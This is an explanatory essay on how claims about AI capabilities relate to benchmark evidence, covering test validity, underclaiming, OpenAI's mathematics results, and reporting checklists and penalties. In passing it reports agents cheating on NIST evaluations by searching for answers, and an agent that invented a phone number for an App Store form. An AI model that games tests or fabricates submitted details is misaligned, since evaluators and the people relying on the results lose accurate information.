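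Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large factor. There may be one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything, or there may be many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customters want all of them. The scores would look much the same either way, but the reason affects how well they predict a model's performance on an unfamiliar task. Good scores should carry over to that task if there is one ability, but if there are many, they will carry over only to the kinds of task the developer worked on. Epoch AI takes the second factor as weak evidence for many abilities. Shibaev and colleagues found that training small models to fix bugs barely helped them with other programming tasks, which is also weak evidence for many abilities.

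*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* offers a third explanation, that the common factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Across 4,395 public models and 19 reasoning tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after the analysis removed the part of each score that size predicted. A standard factor analysis attributed 72% of the shared variation to one factor. In the thesis's preferred analysis, which includes size and uses an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

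The change to an S-shaped curve probably broke up the dominant factor, because a version with that curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The split therefore isn't good evidence that size was responsible for the dominant factor. The preferred analysis predicted scores on new tasks better than an existing method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but chance could explain its average advantage. Size clearly matters, and a moderate correlation remains without it. The cause may not matter much for prediction. If larger models do better at most things, a high score is still a reason to expect other high scores, even if it isn't evidence of a single general intelligence.

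### What the common factor leaves out

These scales compare models with one another, which makes it hard to add people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. The size of a step on the scale also depends on the statistical assumptions. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. "Twice as capable" therefore has no clear meaning on such an index.

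A common factor can't measure anything its benchmarks omit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and are far from covering all economically useful tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that tests billed as measures of intelligence are poor guides to practical performance. They found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, weren't necessarily preferred on LMArena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, though votes are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Dhar and colleagues would stop searching for a hidden trait and measure average performance across a broad, varied set of tasks, which seems sensible for anyone choosing a model.

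Accuracy scores, and any common factor built from them, can't show whether a model declines to answer instead of answering wrongly, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first answers 24 wrongly and declines 16, while the second answers only two wrongly and declines 38. More than a quarter of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about 3% of the second's. Someone who can't check the answers would be much better off with the second model.

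### Bowman's case against underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned against overcorrecting for hype by stressing what models can't do, and gave examples of language researchers doing this. One example involved a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to SQuAD's paragraphs. The best program they tested scored 39 out of 100 on the altered questions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

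Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed trained language models, all from one 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. Newer models could do much better. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one version of the Winograd pronoun puzzles, while DeBERTa, which researchers could have tested with much the same methods, got 96%. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time and that older models make results easier to reproduce. But someone reading the literature would be comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

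Some test sets contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on them by design, and similar models will also do badly, however capable they are. Such questions help find weaknesses, but the score doesn't measure how often the model fails in general.

Bowman gives two reasons why underclaiming is harmful. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who say it doesn't, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Society will also prepare badly for more capable systems if experts understate progress. Bowman offers no data on how companies react, but the first argument is plausible, and the second doesn't depend on how companies react.

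He proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next version and remove its failures. A reported failure can go out of date quickly. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the leading score on a benchmark with a steepness of 3 would rise from 30% to 69% in one year.

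METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% in early 2025 is a harder case. People who cite it as a fact about current tools are underclaiming in Bowman's sense. But METR's second trial was too compromised to give a reliable new figure, so nobody can cite an equally well-supported speed-up for the same kind of work. A failure by older systems can stop being good evidence about newer ones before anyone has shown that the newer ones succeed.

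### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Two announcements about mathematics, a year apart, show why each claim needs checking on its own evidence. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 OpenAI staff posted about GPT-5's work on them, and eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew. The first post sounded modest. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated this.

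Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which the website listed as "open" only because Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 hadn't solved any of the ten itself, so the post didn't exaggerate a true result. Weil deleted the post, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calling the episode "embarrassing".

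Some of the reaction went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", but the episode was hardly evidence about that. It showed that OpenAI's staff had failed to check a claim, and that GPT-5 could find papers a specialist had missed, which is a useful skill for a research assistant. It didn't show whether GPT-5, let alone a later model, could solve an open problem.

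### Results on 372 open problems

Better evidence came in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their unpublished research, and gave AI systems a week to solve them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that an internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five. OpenAI first said six, then withdrew one. The solutions had never been online, so the model couldn't have found them as GPT-5 had. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that checking such proofs takes experts, because the problems require complete arguments in specialised fields instead of short answers.

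In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. Ten solutions in ten attempts would be a much higher success rate than ten in a thousand, although the proofs would be equally valid.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made partial progress on roughly 9% of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to one AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on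 major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Readers don't need to rely on OpenAI's reputation to judge the remaining 719, because anyone with the training can read them. OpenAI also released versions of proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

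The 2025 claim was false because the solutions already existed. In 2026 the model produced new arguments that other people could check, so that claim was sound. Results across so many subjects also support the claim that AI can do original mathematics. They don't show that it can solve 9% of all open problems, because OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and they may be easier than most. The results also came from an internal model, so they didn't show what OpenAI's customers could do with the models then on sale. A claim about a mathematician's whole job would still need evidence about the other tasks involved. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

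### The claim that general AI is impossible

Three days after that release, two longstanding sceptics, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), argued in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They base this on the idea of a non-ergodic process, in which an average over many cases can be a poor guide to what happens in one case over time. In an example they borrow from economics, each round of a bet multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical gambler wins about half the time, and one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of your money, a loss of about 5% a round.

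Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic in much more complicated ways. A learning system fits patterns in past data, and the usual mathematical guarantees hold only if future data come from the same source, which they won't in an open-ended world. Landgrebe and Smith also reject the argument that a computer could in principle simulate a brain because it is a physical system. They say nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for its roughly 10²⁶ particles.

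Landgrebe and Smith may well be right about simulating a brain, but a machine doesn't have to simulate a brain to match what it does. AlphaZero plays better chess than any grandmaster without containing a model of one. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a system will fail. People learn from the past with no guarantee about the future, and they often cope with new situations. Landgrebe and Smith say that brains can do this without preparation and that mathematics can't capture how, but that is the point in dispute, and their argument about guarantees doesn't settle it.

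Their second argument is that contamination, faulty tests and selective reporting have undermined the benchmarks. Much of this is correct, and they fairly concede that bad benchmarks don't prove general AI impossible. But some of their evidence is out of date. They cite scores of about 23% for leading models on SWE-Bench Pro at its release, although the best score more than tripled within eight months. They also rely on a 2025 study of failures by the reasoning models of the time. And while they describe error rates in AI-written code as very high, they say in a footnote that language models are "very effective and efficient" for software engineering if people carefully review the output.

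Landgrebe and Smith predict that testing machines on fresh problems, kept out of the training data, will show that they can't cope with anything new. The mathematics problems used in 2026 come close to that test, and the model passed hundreds of times. These results are strong evidence against the idea that high scores in mathematics come mainly from leaked answers. They don't refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim about open-ended settings, such as a conversation or a hospital ward, because mathematics has fixed rules and those settings don't.

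### What makes a wider inference reasonable

A result supports a wider claim when the system would have been unlikely to achieve it without the wider ability. New solutions to open problems meet this condition, because there was no existing solution to copy and a false proof is hard to pass off as true. Detecting a collapsed lung doesn't meet it when most patients in the images already have a chest tube, because a network can succeed by finding the tube. The number of failed attempts also matters, especially when the claim is about how often a system succeeds.

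Agreement between benchmarks justifies predictions about similar tasks, especially if the benchmarks also agree when comparing models of the same age. If a model leads on several mathematics and coding tests, it will probably do well on another coding test. Predicting how well it will handle customers' complaints is riskier, because that task is less like the ones in the benchmarks. A claim about a trained system also needs evidence from that system, not just from its training method. AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess and Go, for example, but trained a separate network for each game.

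How reliable a model must be to support a wider claim depends on how much harm its mistakes do and how easily someone can catch them. A model that makes progress on only 9% of open problems is very valuable if a proof checker or an expert can reject its bad proofs, but a medical chatbot with the same success rate would be useless, and dangerous if patients believed it. Good average performance isn't enough when someone has a reason to look for weaknesses, as KataGo's losses to a much weaker player showed.

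Negative conclusions need similar care. One model's failure at a task supports the claim that AI can't do it yet only if the best current systems also fail with suitable tools and clear instructions. Even then, the claim needs a date. The claim that AI will never do the task needs an argument that doesn't depend on the failures of today's models.

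## Which reporting rules would keep claims closer to the evidence?

Reporting rules can give readers what they need to judge a result, such as the number of people in a human baseline, and they can change what others later say about it. Most existing rules aim to inform readers, which doesn't guarantee that others will describe the result accurately. For example, Stanford's CheXNet preprint listed the missing side views and patient histories as limitations, but headline writers left them out.

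### Checklists in medicine

Medical journals have used reporting rules the longest. CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, dates from 1996, and researchers and editors have since adapted it and related checklists for studies of AI.

STARD-AI (2025) covers diagnostic accuracy studies, which compare a program's answers with a ground truth, as CheXNet's makers did. The older STARD checklist already required researchers to explain how they determined the correct answers, say whether those interpreting the tests had clinical information, and give the precision of their accuracy figures. STARD-AI adds or changes 18 items. Researchers now also describe where their data came from, how they divided them between training and testing, and how they considered bias against particular groups of patients. A reader can then see whether the researchers tested the program outside the hospitals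 that supplied its training images.

DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small-scale use of a program in live clinics. Its 17 AI-specific items include how staff used the program, how often they agreed with it, what errors occurred and how the work changed. Google's eye-screening system in Thailand had problems with rejected images and slow uploads, which an accuracy study can easily miss.

CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 reporting items for randomised trials. Researchers should, for example, name the software version, explain how they handled missing or poor-quality data, describe how the output fed into decisions, and report any analysis of the software's errors. The version matters because a company may update its product after the trial.

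A poor study can satisfy nearly all of these items as long as the paper describes its flaws. CONSORT does call for an interpretation consistent with the results, but researchers and editors have to judge what that means. None of the three checklists covers press releases.

### Checklists for benchmarks

Bean and colleagues turned their review of 445 language-model benchmarks into an eight-part checklist. Under it, benchmark makers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions and explain any reuse of old data. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and argue that the test measures what they say it does.

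Bean and colleagues applied the checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GSM8K's makers had noticed that arithmetic slips could hide sound reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would instead let a model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 and have the scoring software calculate the result, so that scores don't depend on whether a laboratory gave its model a calculator. GSM8K's makers also did no error analysis, which might have shown whether models failed at reading, reasoning or arithmetic. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item. They suggest printing the checklist in an appendix with a reason for each item skipped, and offer an interactive version.

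Wei and colleagues' checklist for human baselines addresses weak comparison groups and unequal conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, has similar, detailed items. Developers following it report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Developers without a human baseline explain why and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

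Rules like these would have required anyone quoting GPT-4's "top 10%" result on the bar exam to add that the comparison was with February candidates. They would have had less effect on Microsoft's talk of "medical superintelligence", because the company's paper already disclosed the limits placed on the doctors in its comparison.

### Error bars on a lead

Error bars help readers judge whether a benchmark lead could be due to chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

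A reader comparing two models might check whether their intervals overlap, but that is too strict when both answered the same questions, because it ignores how often they got the same ones right. Only the disagreements matter in that case. If b is the number of questions that only the first model got right, c the number that only the second got right, and n the total, then:

standard error of the lead ≈ √(b + c) / n

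Suppose one model scores 85% and another 83% on the same 1,000 questions. If we treat the scores as coming from separate samples of questions, the 95% interval around the 2-point lead runs from about −1 to +5. But suppose the first model got 51 questions right that the second missed, and the second got 31 right that the first missed. Comparing them question by question then gives a standard error of about √82 / 1,000, or 0.9 points, and an interval from about 0.2 to 3.8, which supports a real but small lead.

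Evaluators can also work out in advance how many questions they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point lead between models that score around 85%, they need about 2,200 questions per model if the models answer separate sets. If both models answer the same questions and disagree on 8% of them, about 700 are enough. NIST has tried a more elaborate statistical model on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it estimated uncertainty more precisely than the usual techniques.

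A confidence interval doesn't reveal faults in the test itself. A narrow one around CheXNet's score wouldn't have shown that the ground truth was the opinion of the same radiologists the model was compared with. An interval also doesn't stop researchers from picking whichever metric favours their system. They can prevent that by choosing the main measure before seeing the results, as the researchers on the MASAI breast-screening trial did with their 20% margin.

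### Secret test questions

Benchmark makers can reduce contamination by publishing a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers filter the test out of their training data. This works only if developers do the filtering, so keeping questions secret is safer. ISED recommends withholding a large part of the test set, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. If a model does much better on the published part than on the secret part, contamination is a likely reason.

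*NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets in a secure environment, starting with image analysis. Agents need further precautions because they can cheat during the test, for example by searching for the answers online. After finding cheating in its own agent evaluations, NIST's AI centre suggested reviewing the transcripts, closing loopholes in the tasks and setting clear rules about what agents may do.

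Secret benchmarks are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's engineers could find faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tests. Readers of a score on a secret benchmark have to trust whoever holds the questions, so an organisation with no stake in the result is best suited to hold them.

### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft, released in January 2026, of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft directly addresses inflated claims by advising evaluators not to generalise beyond what the benchmark covers, and it also advises them to quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*).

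The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its own guide in July. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits the claims they can make. It also warns that a model may do badly only because nobody gave it suitable prompts, a common cause of underclaiming. But the guide does not cover how to interpret results, where much of the inflation happens.

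NIST's later drafts deal with what happens when people use AI. In August, NIST (2026) proposed a framework for assessing real-world impact. In November, it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" means "super intelligence". Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. NIST is accepting comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

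### Open-world evaluation

Benchmarks favour tasks that a script can grade, and an agent may fail a task for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, therefore recommend also giving agents a few long, messy real-world tasks and studying closely what happens. In these evaluations, people may step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability being tested.

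In the first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the certificates, screenshots, privacy policy and forms that Apple requires. After they had done two dry runs, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app and submit it, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

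A pass-or-fail result would have hidden that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and that the app Apple approved had a sound switch that did nothing.

This kind of test has much better construct validity than a benchmark, because publishing an app is the task itself. It can also give early warning: Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers. But they accept that such tests can't rank agents reliably. Other groups can't repeat a run exactly, human help makes it hard to tell what the agent achieved alone, and luck may affect the results more than the difference between two agents does. One success in one attempt shows that an agent can publish an app, but it leaves the success rate very uncertain, with a Wilson interval from about 21% to 100%.

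Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to make such results easier to interpret by stating which capability they are measuring, recording every intervention, publishing the logs, monitoring the agent in real time, doing dry runs and reporting the cost. The rule on interventions would also make company announcements easier to interpret, such as GitHub's, which did not mention the colleagues who helped with its Rust rewrite.

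### Do researchers follow the checklists?

In 2022 a team led by Deborah Plana reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine and found none that met every item on the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist. In 93% of the trials, the researchers hadn't assessed how poor-quality or missing data affected the software. A team led by Alexander Martindale reviewed 65 trials in 2024 and found that the median trial met 90% of the items, though researchers still often left out the software's version. But researchers said they had used CONSORT-AI in only ten of those trials, and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it, so the checklist itself probably explains little of the 90%.

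Enforcing a reporting checklist seems to matter more than publishing it. Sally Hopewell and colleagues studied trial abstracts in five leading medical journals before and after the 2008 release of a CONSORT checklist for abstracts. In the journals whose editors actively enforced the checklist, the average abstract eventually included 5.4 of nine items, about 50% more than expected from the earlier trend. The other journals showed no significant improvement. The study measured whether researchers supplied the details, so it doesn't show whether their claims became more accurate.

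Reporting is much worse for AI benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that collects published scores and flags missing information. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the platform had reports from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' reports included none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' included 16.6% on average. Some settings may appear in an original report but not in the sources the platform collects.

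In *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of the pairs had scores from only one party, so most scores had no independent check. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of those differences may mean little. The paper doesn't show that the scores are wrong, but readers often can't tell why two scores differ.

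### A trial with press releases

Reporting rules for papers don't cover the press releases and news stories about them. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better press releases lead to better news. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 health releases shortly before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one or both of two changes, or to a control group in which they only suggested swapping an unimportant word, such as "drink" for "beverage".

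One change matched the headline and main claim to the evidence. A release about a correlation would say that wine "may increase" cancer risk, while a release about an experiment could say "increases". The other added a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause. The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release was in.

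| What the news contained | Suggestions made | No such suggestions | Release had it | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about causation | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

The first two columns of figures compare releases by the group they were randomly assigned to, and only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. The last two compare releases by what they finally contained. The gaps there are much larger, but press offices that write careful releases may differ in other ways, so that comparison can't prove causation.

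Much of the difference between the two comparisons arises because press offices often did not accept the researchers' suggestions. They accepted only 9 of 22 for headlines and 35 of 59 for main claims. Many drafts were also cautious before the researchers saw them. Among releases about correlations, 91% of those that received suggestions ended up with a cautious main claim, compared with 82% of the rest. In news about such studies, the main claim matched the evidence 30 percentage points more often when the release's main claim did. A 9-point difference between the groups of releases would therefore change the news by only about 3 points, close to the 2 points in the table.

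The more careful releases didn't clearly lose coverage, as 55% of releases made the news whether or not suggestions were made about their claims. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because its interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.7 to 1.3, which corresponds to coverage of about 46% to 61%.

Criticism alone may also reduce exaggeration. Bratton and colleagues found that 28% of press releases about correlations overstated them in the first half of 2014, and 13% a year later, after the original study of exaggerated press releases had attracted wide attention. An earlier analysis found a rate of 19% in 2011, so the 2014 rate may just have been unusually high. All of this evidence comes from health news, where the usual mistake is to turn a correlation into a cause. Turning a test score into a claim about a profession is a different mistake, but a press officer could correct it in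 much the same way.

### Penalties for false claims

US companies must have evidence for factual claims before advertising them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied this rule to AI. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

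In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, because the tool's makers had built it to classify academic writing. Workado had allegedly based a claim about all text on one kind of text, whereas DoNotPay had allegedly not tested whether its product could do the job it advertised.

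Texas has gone further and imposed a reporting rule. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patient records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. In a 2024 settlement with the state, the company agreed that whenever it advertises such figures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculated them. It denied wrongdoing. All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

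Consumer law covers advertising, so it doesn't apply to most research papers or news stories. It also works best against specific claims, because courts often excuse vague boasts that no reasonable buyer would take literally. A company might therefore avoid liability by replacing a number with a phrase like "human-level". Nobody seems to have measured whether these cases have made other companies more careful.

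### A model claim

A claim that follows most of these rules can fit into a few sentences:

> [System and version], tested in [month and year], scored [metric, with 95% interval] on [number and source of questions or cases], which test [task]. [Number and kind of people], working under [conditions], scored [metric, with interval]. The test did not cover [related skills or duties that readers might assume it covered].

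For the bar exam result, it might read:

> In a March 2023 study, a pre-release version of GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400 on one Uniform Bar Exam. It answered 75.7% of the 200 multiple-choice questions correctly (95% interval about 69% to 81%), and the researchers marked its essays instead of official graders. This is a passing score, and a later estimate placed it near the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. The exam did not test finding relevant cases, advising clients or other everyday legal work.

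The first sentence gives no interval for the total because nobody has a good estimate of the error in the essay marks. A headline writer can't use all of this, but "GPT-4 passes the bar exam" would still be a fair summary.

### Cost, box-ticking and other objections

Recruiting specialists for a human baseline takes money and time, and many independent evaluators have little of either. But an evaluator who already has the scores can calculate an uncertainty interval in minutes and name the comparison group in one clause. An evaluator who can't recruit specialists can still follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* by explaining why the report has no human baseline. The report should then make fewer claims about people, because it has less evidence to support them.

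Checklists can also turn into box-ticking. Reuel and colleagues point out that filling in forms duplicates work and that researchers have seldom adopted this kind of documentation. Their platform reduces the work by extracting the details from existing sources, but somebody still has to judge whether the underlying test was any good.

Rule-making is slow compared with AI development. The STARD-AI group announced its plans in 2020 and published the checklist in 2025, while OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation within a year. Advice about particular benchmarks goes out of date quickly, but a rule to state who took the test, how many questions it had and which model answered them would have been as useful for Deep Blue as it is now. ISED warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming or hold back innovation, which is a reason to standardise what evaluators disclose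 and let them choose their tests.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies can ignore voluntary rules. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a European Commission review of about 110 critiques, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues describe commercial incentives to chase high scores. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on the ARC-AGI puzzles. A rule to report costs would reveal such spending, but a company has no obvious reason to adopt it alone.

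Buyers and regulators have more leverage, because a hospital or government department can refuse to consider a product whose maker won't describe its tests. The EU's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role, and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to show external validity and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to meeting those requirements. Giving scores legal weight could strengthen the incentive to game them, which makes independent testing more important.

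### Which rules have evidence behind them?

A rule can improve a measurement without changing what people claim. The evidence for keeping test questions secret shows only that it improves measurement. New questions corrected inflated scores on GSM8K, for example, but a journalist can exaggerate an accurate score too.

| Rule | Error it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Journals enforce a checklist | Missing details about data, people or software | Good evidence of fuller reporting, none on the accuracy of claims |
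| Press officers match wording to evidence | Inflation in retellings | Consistent links between releases and news, plus a small effect on headlines in a randomised trial |
| Evaluators use secret or new questions | Contamination | Good evidence of more accurate scores |
| Evaluators report the interval around a lead | Treating chance differences as wins | Sound statistics, but no test of the effect on claims |
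| Researchers describe the human baseline and its conditions | Weak comparison groups and unequal conditions | Plausible |
| Developers report every attempt | Passing off the best try as typical | Plausible |
| Authors state what the test left out | Moving from a task to a skill or job | Plausible |
| Critics name the model, its date and any stronger ones available | Underclaiming | Plausible |
| Regulators penalise unsupported advertising | False claims about products | Several settlements, no measure of deterrence |

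A "plausible" rule addresses a documented error, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes what people claim. It may not, since the MASAI trial paper gave the confidence interval and several writers still left it out. Adams and colleagues have shown how to test this. Press offices could add the model claim to a random half of their AI releases, and coders who don't know which releases included it could compare the resulting stories with the papers. To avoid the compliance problem in the Adams trial, the press offices would have to agree in advance to use the wording.
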